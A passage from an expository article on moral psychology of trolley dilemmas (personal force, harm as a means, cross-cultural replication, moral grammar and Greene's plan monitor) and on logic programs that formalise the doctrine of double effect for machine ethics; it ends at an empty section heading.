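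This helps explain a puzzling result from Greene and colleagues. The two trapdoor stories scored only about 5 out of 9, roughly the same as the deliberate shove and apparently below Loop. Trapdoor involves no personal force, but it moves the man into the trolley's path. Greene and colleagues suggest that people see dropping someone as an intentional harm in addition to the collision.

Waldmann and Dieterich attribute their results to "intervention myopia", a tendency to focus on whatever the agent acts on and compare what happens to it with and without the act. If the employee diverts the train, people focus on the train, which hits either ten people or two. If he moves the small bus, they focus on the bus, whose passengers either live or die, and pay less attention to the ten people.

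If they are right, moving the victim should make people care less about the lives saved, as well as making the act itself more repellent. An ordinary rating can't separate these, but a method that Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, used can. It pairs each dilemma with a version in which the harm does no good overall. In one dilemma, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by hitting an old woman. In its partner, the driver would have to hit a group of children instead. Someone who cares only about outcomes refuses in the second version and not in the first, while someone who simply rejects harm refuses in both. The method turns each person's refusals into two numbers:

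U = share refused when harm does no good − share refused when harm saves more people

D = share refused when harm saves more people ÷ (1 − U)

U measures concern for the outcome and D measures aversion to doing harm. A person who refuses 90% of the pointless harms and 60% of the useful ones has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Ludwig and colleagues found that D was higher and U lower when the harm was a means of saving others, and also when the agent inflicted the harm in person. They define inflicting harm in person more broadly than Greene and colleagues define personal force. U would be expected to fall if participants paid less attention to the people saved.

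Myopia can't be the whole explanation. In a pilot study, the effect disappeared when students saw both kinds of story, because they carried their verdict over from one to the other. The gap between Switch and Footbridge remains even when people compare the two cases.

### The same effect in 45 countries

Most of this evidence comes from Americans and Germans. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments on force in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, most often because the participants already knew about moral dilemmas of this kind. Some had also failed attention checks or misunderstood the task.

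The table gives the effect of force in standard deviations. It also gives Bayes factors for Greene and colleagues' earlier finding that force and means combine. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Bago and colleagues treated values above 10 as strong evidence.

| Cluster | Effect of force, trolley | Effect of force, speedboat | Bayes factor for the combination, trolley | Same, including people who knew the dilemmas |
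|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 | 150 billion | over 10³⁰ |

Force lowered the ratings in every cluster and in both stories, whether or not the analysis included people who knew the dilemmas. The Western effect of 0.29, about 0.6 of a point on the nine-point scale, is somewhat smaller than the original 0.40.

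The evidence that force matters mainly when the harm is a means varies more by region. It is overwhelming in the West, but in the South it depends on which participants are included, and in the East it is inconclusive. Sample sizes may explain much of this difference. After exclusions, this part of the trolley study had 2,971 Western participants, 690 Southern and 323 Eastern. A rule that combines the two conditions therefore fits Western judgements well, but it may not fit everybody's.

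Bago and colleagues expected people in collectivist cultures to react more strongly to force and intention, but found no strong association. A worldwide effect could still come from upbringing, since, as they note, all cultures regulate violence between people. Jiang and Harvey similarly argue that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for attributing the worldwide ranking of Switch, Loop and Footbridge to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms.

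### Judging an act from its effort

All of these experiments used written stories that told people what the agent was doing and why, but a robot has to start from moving objects. In *Moral Kinematics*, Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012) studied how physical factors affect moral judgements about harm. In their account, people reach a verdict directly from visible features, such as how far an agent travels to push someone. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) argue that people first use the movement to infer what the agent wants and what difference the agent made, and then base their judgement on those inferences.

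Their scenes are short animations with three objects. A fireball burns one character, the patient, who can't see it. The other character, the agent, can see it and is immune. The agent might, for example, push the patient into the fireball. Sosa and colleagues start from the assumption that people act when the reward is worth the cost:

U(s, a) = R(s) − C(a)

Here U is the agent's utility, R(s) is the reward from the resulting state of the world, and C(a) is the cost of the action. An observer can't see the reward but can infer it from the cost, which is partly visible. An agent who works hard to get the patient burned must want it badly, and the more the agent wants it, the worse the observer judges the agent.

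The model measures cost as physical effort. A physics engine simulates the scene, and the model adds up the force that the agent exerts at each moment:

badness ∝ c(a₀) + c(a₁) + … + c(a_T)

If the agent pushes with 5 units of force for 4 time steps, the total effort is 20. Pushing with 5 units for one step gives 5, which implies a weaker wish to harm. The model counts only effort that serves the harm, so running in circles first doesn't make the agent look worse. Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that this measure leaves out fatigue, delay and mental effort.

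The published version adds the agent's causal role. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg describes the general method of simulating what would have happened otherwise and comparing it with what did happen. This method also predicts how people assign causes when objects collide, and how much responsibility they give to someone who helps or hinders.

The model did well in three experiments. In the first, 46 people watched 11 pairs of clips and said which clip in each pair was morally worse. They chose the one with more effort 79% of the time. In the second, people rated 17 clips, and the simulated effort correlated at 0.91 with how much effort they thought the agent had made. The third used 20 clips and asked each question of a separate group. Perceived effort correlated at 0.94 with how bad people thought the agent's action was, and adding causal role did not improve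 the prediction. Adding causal role did improve the prediction of how responsible people thought the agent was, raising the correlation from 0.83 with effort alone to 0.95.

Those correlations with moral judgement use the effort that human viewers reported. The effort that the physics engine calculated correlated with badness at only 0.72 in both the second and third experiments. A machine would have only the calculated figure, unless someone gave it a model of how people perceive effort.

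A much simpler measure, whether the agent moved at all, also predicted the moral ratings well, with a correlation of 0.92 in the second experiment and 0.88 in the third. In the second experiment, a set of eight such visible features predicted new ratings about as well as effort and causal role did. In the third, effort predicted badness clearly better than the features did. In scenes this simple, the evidence therefore only slightly favours the idea that people infer what the agent wants.

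None of the fireball scenes involves saving five people. Applied to the trolley cases, the model plausibly ranks Footbridge as worse than Trapdoor, since a heavy man is harder to push than a switch. But it would also rank pushing a stiff switch as worse than pushing a smooth one. And the effort of the push no longer shows a wish to harm, because the agent may be pushing only to save the five. The shove in Rescue Push could take as much effort as the one in Footbridge, yet it is evidence of goodwill. In Collide, the sprint for the switch is hard work, but none of that effort serves the harm, so the model would assign the runner little blame, as people do. The program can produce these answers only if it already has information about which effort serves which goal.

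A program must also distinguish the agent from other objects. In Sosa's code for *Moral Dynamics*, separate files define the agents, the environments, collision handling and each scenario, so the model never has to find a person in a camera image.

### The rule as a predicate

A machine that can simulate a scene can check a version of the directness rule. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a situation, written here as 1 or 0.

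- F = 1 if the agent's muscles supply the force that first sets the victim moving, either through the agent's body or through a rigid object.
- P = 1 if the act moves the victim before the threat reaches him.
- H = 1 if the victim ends up worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

The machine finds P and H by running the simulation with and without the act and comparing what happens to the victim. It finds F by taking the moment when his paths in the two runs separate and tracing the force on him back through whatever is touching him. In Footbridge with a pole, the trace runs from the man to the pole, then to Joe's hands and muscles. In Trapdoor, the floor gives way and the only force left is gravity. The force has to be traced at that moment because gravity is also the main force moving the man in Footbridge once he is over the edge.

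The simplest form of the directness rule forbids an act when F × H = 1. It correctly permits Rescue Push because H measures the man's injuries against the death he would otherwise have suffered.

The experiments suggest a further condition, N, which is 1 if the agent's plan depends on what happens to the victim. They also suggest that moving the victim and using force on him both matter, so one could score an act as H × N × (P + F), with higher scores for worse acts.

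| Case | F | P | H | N | F × H | H × N × (P + F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Allows | 0 |
| Footbridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Forbids | 2 |
| Trapdoor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Allows | 1 |
| Loop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allows | 0 |
| Collide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Forbids | 0 |
| Rescue Push | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Allows | 0 |

The directness rule agrees with most people on five of the six cases, but it forbids Collide, which most people accept. The score corrects this and puts Trapdoor between Footbridge and Loop, where people put it. This is weak support for the score, because it was based on the same experiments. A fair test needs cases that played no part in its design, and the score already fits the deliberate shove poorly. The shove scores 2, as Footbridge does, but people rated it about the same as Trapdoor. Greene and colleagues suspect that people were more lenient because Joe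 doesn't use the man for anything.

The score also doesn't separate Loop from Switch. That fits the two experiments with looping tracks, but not the Moral Machine, where Loop got less approval than Switch. And N isn't a physical fact. If two runners hit the man with the same force at the same spot, one because he was in the way and the other to make him fall, the simulation would be identical.

### Muscles, motors and commands

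Even F has unclear boundaries. Greene and colleagues leave open whether pulling is the same as pushing, and whether throwing something at a person counts as personal force, since the object has left the agent's hand by the time it hits. Their own Collide case resembles throwing, because much of the blow comes from speed that the runner's legs built up earlier. Greene and colleagues also suggest that force may be a proxy for something else, such as the chance for agent and victim to respond to each other as they struggle.

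Thomson's wobbling handrail raises a similar question. If the rail shoves the man as it moves, the agent's muscles push him by means of a rigid object, and F = 1. If the rail only stops holding him up, gravity makes him fall, and F = 0. A small difference in how the rail bends would change the verdict.

Ludwig and colleagues instead call a dilemma personal if the agent carries out the harmful act, and impersonal if the agent only starts a process that does the harm by itself. A doctor who takes a drug away from one patient to give it to five others acts personally, though nobody applies force to anyone. If the doctor types a command and a computer-controlled drip redirects the drug, the act is impersonal. Driving a car into someone is personal on this definition, but it does not involve personal force as Greene and colleagues define it, because an engine moves the car.

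Neither definition carries over easily to a machine. A robot has no muscles, so if the rule is read literally, F is always 0 and a robot arm could shove a man off a bridge without breaking it. Replacing "muscles" with "motors that the agent controls" would make the arm's shove count. But suppose a program runs all the machinery in a station, including a motorised platform that can tip a passenger onto the track. The program controls that motor as directly as another program controls the arm, so F = 1. If a human guard presses a button to tip the same platform, F = 0 because the guard's muscles move only the button, even though the passenger falls in the same way. The distinction between doing and starting a process is no easier to apply, since everything a program does, including moving an arm, begins with a command.

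P avoids these problems. It compares the victim's path with and without the act, regardless of whether a hand, a motor or a trapdoor makes the difference. An engineer could apply it to a robot, a building or a person without deciding where the agent's body ends. However, P treats Footbridge and Trapdoor alike, although people approve of the switch about twice as often as the push. A machine would also need F to predict how people react to other people.

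## Harm as a means: how the mind may compute the verdict

No physical simulation can show whether N holds, that is, whether the agent's plan depends on what happens to the victim. But readers of the trolley stories easily work out, without being told, that the collision is part of the plan in Footbridge but not in Switch.

Two theories try to explain how people reach the verdict. In both, the mind turns a story into a structured description of the plan and then checks that description against something like a rule. A legal scholar based one theory on the law of battery, and a psychologist based the other on the idea of a crude alarm.

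### From a story to an act tree

*Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) compares moral judgement with language. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by supposing that people have an unconscious grammar, and Mikhail supposes that they have an unconscious moral grammar too. He thinks two legal rules explain a very large class of trolley judgements. One is the prohibition of intentional battery, which forbids harmful contact with another person's body without consent. The other is the doctrine of double effect, which provides an exception to that prohibition.

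Mikhail (2011), in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, a chapter of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, sets out a formal model. The rules don't apply directly to a story, because a story leaves out most of what they mention. Switch says that the trolley will kill a man, but not that it will touch him, or what the bystander intends. In the model, the mind adds the missing information in steps:

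1. It puts the events in the order in which they happen.
2. It breaks verbs down into causes and effects. "Kill" becomes "cause to die", and a death under a trolley implies that the trolley touched the victim.
3. It marks effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. It assumes, unless the story suggests otherwise, that the agent wants the good effects and not the bad ones. Whatever has to happen on the way to a good effect is then a means, and other effects are side effects.
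5. It looks for wrongs such as battery and homicide, and notes where in the plan they occur.

The result is an act tree, with a trunk that runs from a movement of the agent's body to the agent's goal and side effects that branch off. The word "by" connects the events on the trunk. For example, the bystander saves the five by turning the trolley, and turns the trolley by throwing a switch. The phrase "in order to" tests whether an event belongs on the trunk. Mikhail (2013) points out in *Any Animal Whatever* that most people would not accept that a driver turns a train in order to kill the person on the side track.

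Here are the two standard cases in this form:

| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Hand moves switch, trolley turns, trolley hits the man | Hands push man, he falls, trolley hits him and stops |
| Causes of the rescue | The turn | The push, the fall and the collision |
| Good effect | Five people live | Five people live |
| Bad effect | One man dies | One man dies |
| Intended as means | Turning the trolley | Pushing the man and having the trolley hit him |
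| Battery | The collision, on a side branch | The push and the collision, on the trunk |
| Homicide | The agent knows the man will die | The agent knows the man will die |
| Double-effect exception | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

Both acts initially count as wrongs because in each the agent knowingly causes a harmful collision and a death. The exception permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent intends the good effect but not the wrong itself, the good outweighs the harm, and no better option is available. Switch meets these conditions, but Footbridge fails the first because the agent intends the battery as a means to the good effect. Philosophers dispute whether the pusher also intends the man's death, but this verdict doesn't depend on the answer.

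### Battery as a formula

In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail takes his definition of battery from the Restatements of Torts, which summarise American law on civil wrongs, and puts it in a form that he thinks could help people who want to build ethics into machines. Leaving aside defences such as consent, there are two versions:

battery on purpose = voluntary movement + goal of harmful or offensive contact + harmful contact

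battery with knowledge = voluntary movement + belief that such contact will follow + harmful contact

Footbridge involves battery committed on purpose. Switch involves battery committed knowingly, and so does Collide, because the runner expects to hit the man but does not need to.

The legal definition of battery also helps explain the deliberate shove, in which Joe pushes a man off a narrow footbridge to get past him. Thomson's test doesn't count this as using the man, but Joe shoves him on purpose. Under the legal definition, someone who intends only an offensive contact commits a harmful battery if the contact causes harm. The shove is therefore a battery on the trunk of the plan, which fits the low ratings people gave it.

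Explaining Rescue Push requires the law of defences, which the short formulas leave out. The rescuer also shoves a man on purpose and hurts him, but consent excuses the shove. In law, consent can be hypothetical, and a man about to be hit by a trolley would presumably accept a bruise. Mikhail admits that defences are harder to formalise than battery itself, because they require imagination and taking another person's point of view. Two doctors can make exactly the same movements, yet one may be examining a patient and the other committing an assault, depending on what the patient agreed to and what the doctor intends.

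"Contact" is much broader in law than in the force experiments. It includes pushing someone with a pole, throwing a rock at them, and using a mechanism to drop them in front of a train. In one well-known case, a child pulled away a chair just as an elderly woman was sitting down. He never touched her, but her fall counted as a contact he had caused. Under this definition, Trapdoor is as much a battery as Footbridge, so it is not obvious how the theory could explain why people object to Trapdoor less.

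Mikhail also uses the concept of battery to reinterpret the brain scans that are usually cited as evidence that emotion drives the refusal to push. Greene's 2001 experiment compared 25 "personal" dilemmas with 19 "impersonal" ones. By Mikhail's count, 22 of the personal dilemmas describe deliberate battery or murder, and two more describe rape or sexual battery. Only five of the impersonal ones involve battery, and it is deliberate in only one of them. The rest include tax evasion, insider trading and theft, so it is unsurprising that the personal dilemmas aroused more emotion. On Mikhail's account, people first recognise the act as a battery and then react to it with emotion. The scans don't establish which comes first. Even a purely emotional theory has to explain how the mind picks out the acts that trigger the emotion.

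### Greene's plan monitor

*Moral Tribes* (Greene, 2013) keeps the grammar theory's act tree but changes the account of what inspects it. Greene had at first thought the theory must be wrong, partly because it had no place for emotion and partly because people approve of turning the trolley in Loop.

Greene proposes that the brain has a simple monitor that checks plans for harm and sets off an emotional alarm when it finds any. He suggests that it evolved once our ancestors could plan ahead, and so could plan violence. People who used violence freely risked revenge from the victim or the victim's relatives, and an automatic reluctance to hurt others would have protected them from it.

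The monitor starts at the bodily movement and follows the trunk to the goal, without checking the branches, which are side effects. Greene compares this to remembering a song. Most people can't immediately recall the third line of "I've Been Working on the Railroad", but they can reach it by singing from the beginning. Checking every branch would also take a lot of effort, since any action has countless side effects.

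In Footbridge, the monitor traces the events from moving the hands to pushing the man, his landing on the track and the collision, where it detects harm. In Switch, it traces them from moving the hands to moving the switch, turning the trolley and saving the five, and detects none. Slower, conscious reasoning does take in the man on the side track, but it counts lives and favors the trade in both cases, so the difference between the verdicts comes from the monitor's alarm. Greene calls this the modular myopia hypothesis because the monitor is a module, whose workings are closed to conscious thought, and is short-sighted, in that it misses the man on the side track.

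The hypothesis was designed to explain the Loop case. The trolley can reach the five either straight ahead or round the loop, so the agent has to block both routes. Greene treats turning the trolley away from the five as the main chain. The man's body blocks only the second route, so his death lies on a secondary chain that the monitor doesn't reach.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis* (2014) raises the objection that saving the five in Loop takes a single sequence of events, so calling one part of it secondary seems arbitrary. Greene replies that turning the trolley away makes sense as an action even if one ignores what happens next, whereas the man's blocking the loop makes sense only if the trolley has been turned.

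Equations show what depends on this reply. As before, A = 1 if the agent acts, M = 1 if the man is there, and S = 1 if the five survive. Let D = 1 if the trolley reaches the five directly, and R = 1 if it reaches them by going around the loop.

Footbridge: D = 1 − A × M, and S = 1 − D

Loop: D = 1 − A, R = A × (1 − M), and S = (1 − D) × (1 − R)

In both cases, S equals A × M. But in Loop, M appears only in the equation for R, so a monitor that followed only the direct threat D would never reach the man. If a programmer wrote only S = A × M, the monitor couldn't distinguish the two cases and would sound for both. The hypothesis works only with a rule for splitting a plan into chains, and Greene's test of what "makes sense" on its own isn't yet such a rule.

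Another experiment supports the existence of an alarm but doesn't test whether it ignores side effects. Fiery Cushman, Wendy Mendes and colleagues asked people to act out violence, for example by hitting a fake leg with a hammer or a fake baby's head against a table. Blood vessels in the participants' extremities narrowed when they did this themselves, though they knew that nobody would be hurt. The effect didn't appear when they watched someone else do the same, or when they made similar movements that didn't resemble violence. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Greene may have picked results to suit his evolutionary story.

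Whether the mind has such a module is also disputed. Bammel argues in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* that Greene's whole theory depends on dividing the mind into modules, while rival accounts are gaining support in cognitive science.

### Where the predictions part

*Moral Tribes* gives the share of people who approved of the act in five of the test cases, and adds a sixth case useful for comparing the theories. In this sensor case, one trolley is heading for five people and another is running on a separate track. A bystander can divert the second trolley into a man. A sensor beside him detects the collision and cuts power to the whole system, which stops the first trolley. The man's death is a means of saving the five, but nobody pushes him and the track has no loop.

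| Case | Moral grammar | Plan monitor | Approval in *Moral Tribes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permits | Silent | 87% |
| Footbridge | Forbids | Sounds | 31% |
| Trapdoor | Forbids | Sounds | 63% |
| Loop | Forbids | Silent | 81% |
| Collide | Permits | Silent | 81% |
| Sensor case | Forbids | Sounds | 86% |

The grammar correctly predicts the majority verdict in Switch, Footbridge and Collide, and the monitor does so in those three cases and in Loop. Both mispredict the sensor case, where people approve almost as often as in Switch, although the death is as necessary to the plan as it is in Footbridge. Both also fail to predict that most people approve in Trapdoor.

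The obvious repair is to have the monitor sound only when the harm is on the main chain and the agent also uses personal force. Greene and colleagues had suggested a mechanism of this kind in 2009. The repaired monitor gives the majority verdict in all six cases, but so does a rule that forbids using a person as a means with personal force and doesn't mention chains. Nobody pushes anyone in Loop, so once the rule includes force, Loop is no longer evidence that the mind overlooks secondary chains. However, Greene says that adding some pushing to Loop does not seem to make it as bad as Footbridge, which favours the monitor.

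Neither version explains why 86% approve in the sensor case and only 63% in Trapdoor, a gap Greene acknowledged in 2016. The agent moves a trolley in the sensor case but moves the man himself in Trapdoor. The score H × N × (P + F) adds a point for moving the victim and another for using personal force on him, so it gives the sensor case 0 and Trapdoor 1. Switch also scores 0, and people approve of it at about the same rate as the sensor case. This match is better evidence for the score than its fit to the original six cases, because the sensor case was not used to design it.

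Personal force doesn't fully explain the reaction either. Greene notes that people recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than pushing. By then he thought the most promising explanation was that people learn to feel bad about types of action that have usually turned out badly. If so, people may recoil from firing the gun more because shooting someone has usually turned out badly than because of the structure of any plan.

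### One man or a heavy object

The best defence of the grammar in the Loop case came from Mikhail in 2000 and Hauser and colleagues in 2007, who found that people approved more of turning the trolley when a heavy weight behind the man stopped it than when his body did.

But Greene and colleagues attributed this result to the wording. In Loop, participants read that there was a heavy object on the side track, and then "The heavy object is 1 man". In the other version, they read about "1 man standing on the side-track in front of the heavy object". Only the first description is likely to make people think of the man as a thing for stopping trolleys. When Greene and colleagues removed this difference and ran the comparison again, both versions averaged just under 5.9 on the nine-point scale.

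The lower approval for Loop than for Switch on the Moral Machine doesn't restore support for the earlier finding, because the two cases differ in the shape of the track as well as in the role of the death. The wider set of 19 dilemmas supports the grammar better, because people objected somewhat more to harm as a means even when nobody used personal force.

### Judging by a rule one cannot state

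Both theories put the important step outside conscious thought, so people shouldn't be able to report it. Hauser, Mikhail, Cushman and others tested this in *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (2007) by asking people to judge dilemmas and justify their answers. The pattern of judgements fitted the doctrine of double effect, and it varied little with gender, age, education, religion or nationality within the groups sampled. But most people could not give a justification that accounted for their judgements. For example, "five lives are worth more than one" explains why someone would turn the trolley in Switch, but not why the same person would refuse to push in Footbridge.

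In 2006, Cushman, Young and Hauser examined three principles separately: harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. People's judgements followed all three. They could often cite the difference between acting and failing to act, but had much more trouble stating the difference between means and side effects.

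Some participants noticed what had influenced their judgement and then rejected it as a reason. Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, quote one who had judged pulling a line less harshly than pushing a man, but later wrote that "that view is hard to justify now". If asked for a rule, this person would leave out force, even though it had affected the judgement.

These results count against an older view in psychology that moral judgement is the product of conscious, effortful reasoning, as Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe it in *Our multi-system moral psychology*. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) go further and conclude, from a large web survey and data on patients with brain damage, that some moral judgements rest on unconscious principles that nobody could have learned from explicit teaching. Their conclusion leaves open whether people are born with these principles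 or pick them up from examples.

People may not have the principle at all. A monitor that responds to pushing and checks only the main chain would produce judgements that mostly fit the doctrine of double effect, without containing the doctrine. We would expect people to fail to state the principle whether they follow it unconsciously or don't follow it at all. Surveys can distinguish these possibilities only by using cases where the rules give different answers. In two such cases, Loop and the sensor case, most people's judgements depart from double effect.

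A brain-imaging study summarised by Cushman and Greene looked for conscious rules behind a related judgement, the usual tendency to condemn harmful omissions less than harmful actions. Activity in a region associated with the deliberate use of rules was greatest in the people who condemned omissions most. If people were excusing omissions by applying an explicit rule, it should have been greatest in those who excused them most. The result suggests that treating an omission as severely as an action takes deliberate thought, and that the usual leniency is automatic.

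Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of trolley-like cases to about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, then asked whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. Cushman and Greene report that those who had seen a case like Switch before one like Footbridge were about 30% more likely to accept it than those who had seen them in reverse order. The effect was just as strong among specialists in ethics with a PhD. The order had changed their judgements of the cases, and they seem to have chosen a principle to match.

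### What a programmer can collect

A programmer who asks people for their rule is therefore likely to get a remark about the number of lives, an admission that they don't know, or a principle that depends on which story they heard first. People's verdicts on cases are more useful. Greene and colleagues detected the effect of personal force by comparing verdicts on nearly identical stories, without participants having to know that it mattered.

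The same method could produce training data or test cases for a machine, but only if researchers control the stories carefully. A program trained on the early Loop studies might have learned to reject cases because they contained the words "heavy object". Researchers also need to control for the order of cases, either by showing each person only one case or by varying the order and measuring its effect.

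Even clean data can fit several rules. Suppose the trolley is already heading onto the loop, and the agent has to push a man onto the loop to stop it from coming round to the five. The score is the same as in Footbridge, because the agent pushes a man whose body the plan needs. The monitor's output depends on whether blocking the loop is now the main chain, which it seems to be, since the trolley is already on its way there. If the agent must first turn the trolley and then push the man, the score stays the same, but the monitor might not detect the push. A difference in approval between these two stories would be evidence that people do lose track of the second chain.

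## Rules written in logic and in causal models

Programs that permit turning the trolley in Switch and forbid the push in Footbridge have existed since 2007. Most of them apply the doctrine of double effect. Mikhail's grammar does too, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, judged its notation too informal for a computer to run. A working program has to contain everything its verdict depends on, so anyone who reads the code can see which parts are general and which parts the programmer wrote for the particular case.

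### Labelling the killing by hand

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote programs for six trolley cases in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. Four are Switch, Footbridge, Loop and Trapdoor. The fifth is the version of Loop with a heavy weight behind the man. In the sixth, a switch brings down the whole footbridge, which stops the trolley, and a man happens to be standing on the bridge.

A prospective logic program works out what would follow from each available action and then chooses among the results. For Footbridge, the programmer supplies facts, such as that John is human, heavy and standing nearby. The programmer also supplies the rules that shoving something puts it on the track, that a heavy thing on the track stops the trolley, and that a human on the track dies. The program derives that shoving John would save the five and kill one. A constraint then rules out any option whose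 outcome is labeled "intentional killing", which blocks the push. The program prefers whichever remaining option has the fewest deaths.

The constraint is general, but the programmer has to write the conditions for the label "intentional killing". In Footbridge, the code attaches the label whenever the thing that stops the trolley is human, so if a rock stands on the bridge in John's place, the program shoves the rock. In Switch, the programmer wrote directly into the code that turning the trolley saves the men without an intentional killing.

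In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) objected that such a program receives the moral answer as an input, and that every new story needs a new program. This is fair for Switch but a little harsh on the other five cases, which share almost the same two lines of code. Those lines label a killing intentional if a human stops the trolley and unintentional if an object does. They amount to a crude version of Thomson's test, but they don't refer to anyone's intentions. If the man in Collide were heavy, and happened to land in front of the trolley and stop it after the runner knocked him off the bridge, the code would label his death an intentional killing.

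Pereira and Saptawijaya report that their programs' results agree with most people's judgements. They used Mikhail's summary of those judgements, in which people reject the act in both Loop and Trapdoor. In Greene's later figures, most people approved of the act in both cases, so the programs match the doctrine better than they match people's judgements.

The same paper also applies a rival principle, Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. In Loop, a man is already standing on the side track, and the agent turns the trolley because it will hit him. Kamm permits this. If the side track is empty, the agent has to turn the trolley and then shove a man onto the track in order to have him hit, which Kamm forbids. The program labels hitting a man who was already there differently from hitting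 a man whom the agent placed there. Switching from double to triple effect then means changing one line, provided the programmer has already labeled the outcomes correctly.

### Finding the means in a chain of events

Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to infer whether a harm was a means. They kept moral terms out of the physical description and put the doctrine of double effect in a separate layer. The description uses the event calculus, a logic for tracking what events make true or false over time. They wrote it in answer set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them.

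A single description covers both Switch and Footbridge. The train starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and another is on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the person off the bridge onto section 2. The programmer supplies these positions and the effects of four kinds of event: a push, a throw of the switch, the train moving to the next section, and a crash. A crash halts the train and kills whoever it hits. The programmer also lists which facts are rights, such as being alive, and the program counts an event as undesirable if it makes one of them false.

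If the agent pushes, the train reaches section 2 after two steps, crashes into the man and stops. Without that crash it would have run on to section 4. The program therefore derives that the push causes one undesirable event, which in turn prevents another. The rule that blocks the push is short:

an act is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event

If the agent throws the switch, the train kills the person on the side track, but that crash doesn't protect the five. The solver lists throwing the switch as the event that prevented their deaths, so the rule doesn't apply. Three similar rules cover other ways of getting a good result through a bad one, and further rules compare the numbers of people affected. When Berreby and colleagues swapped the numbers on the two tracks, the program forbade throwing the switch too.

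This is a clear advance, because nobody has to label the killing as intentional and the rule doesn't mention trolleys. The program doesn't treat pushing as bad in itself, and forbids the push only because of how the rescue works. But Berreby and colleagues equate using a harm with the harm's happening to do some good, and a harm can do good without the agent using it. Suppose there is a second person on the side track, a little way behind the first. Because a crash halts the train, the first person's death now saves the second. By the published rules, one undesirable event has prevented another, so the program would forbid the switch. Yet no more people die than before, and the agent's plan, which can't be inferred from the causal chain alone, is the same.

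*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) continued this line of work with a better account of causes. It warns against modelling the man's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, because the model then can't distinguish pulling the lever from shooting him. It also warns against comparing the world before and after the act and attributing every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots the man before the trolley arrives, that method attributes his death to the person at the lever. It is better to model the lever's effect on the trolley's movement and have the program derive the later effects.

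Sarmiento and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm that has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same moment, and either discharge alone would have left a village without drinking water. Neither discharge was necessary for the harm, since the other would still have caused it. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore use a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Both discharges count as causes under this test.

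The same difficulty can arise in the bridge case. Suppose the agent pushes two heavy men, either of whom would have stopped the trolley. If one man is removed, the other still stops it and the five live. A program that removes the victims one at a time would therefore classify neither man's body as a means of saving the five. Under Wright's test, both were causes of the rescue.

### Taking the victim out of the description

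Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give their program some representation of what the agent intends. They use the deontic cognitive event calculus, which extends the event calculus with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. An act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. Nothing forbids the act.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one.
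4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To check the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. This test is close to Thomson's and separates Switch from Footbridge in the same way.

They ran these two cases with two people to save instead of five. Each death counted as −1, and the net benefit had to exceed 0.5. Each description contained fewer than 40 statements, and simulating the act took about a second. The program had no rule against pushing people and rejected the push only because it failed the fourth condition, the test for means.

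The agent's intention came indirectly from the programmer, who wrote that the agent ought to save both people on the track. The logic turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the agent should ideally derive the obligation from something more basic. They also left out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, because it requires reasoning that is hard to compute.

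They argue that a program can't check the doctrine from an agent's behaviour alone. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and kills them whenever it can. Only the other car satisfies the doctrine, but recordings of the two collisions would look the same. A system therefore has to expose its intentions before anyone can verify it, which rules out a complete black box.

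The deletion test has the same weakness as Thomson's. It allows the deliberate shove off the narrow footbridge, because Joe's plan would work even better without the man.

### The bridge in five variables

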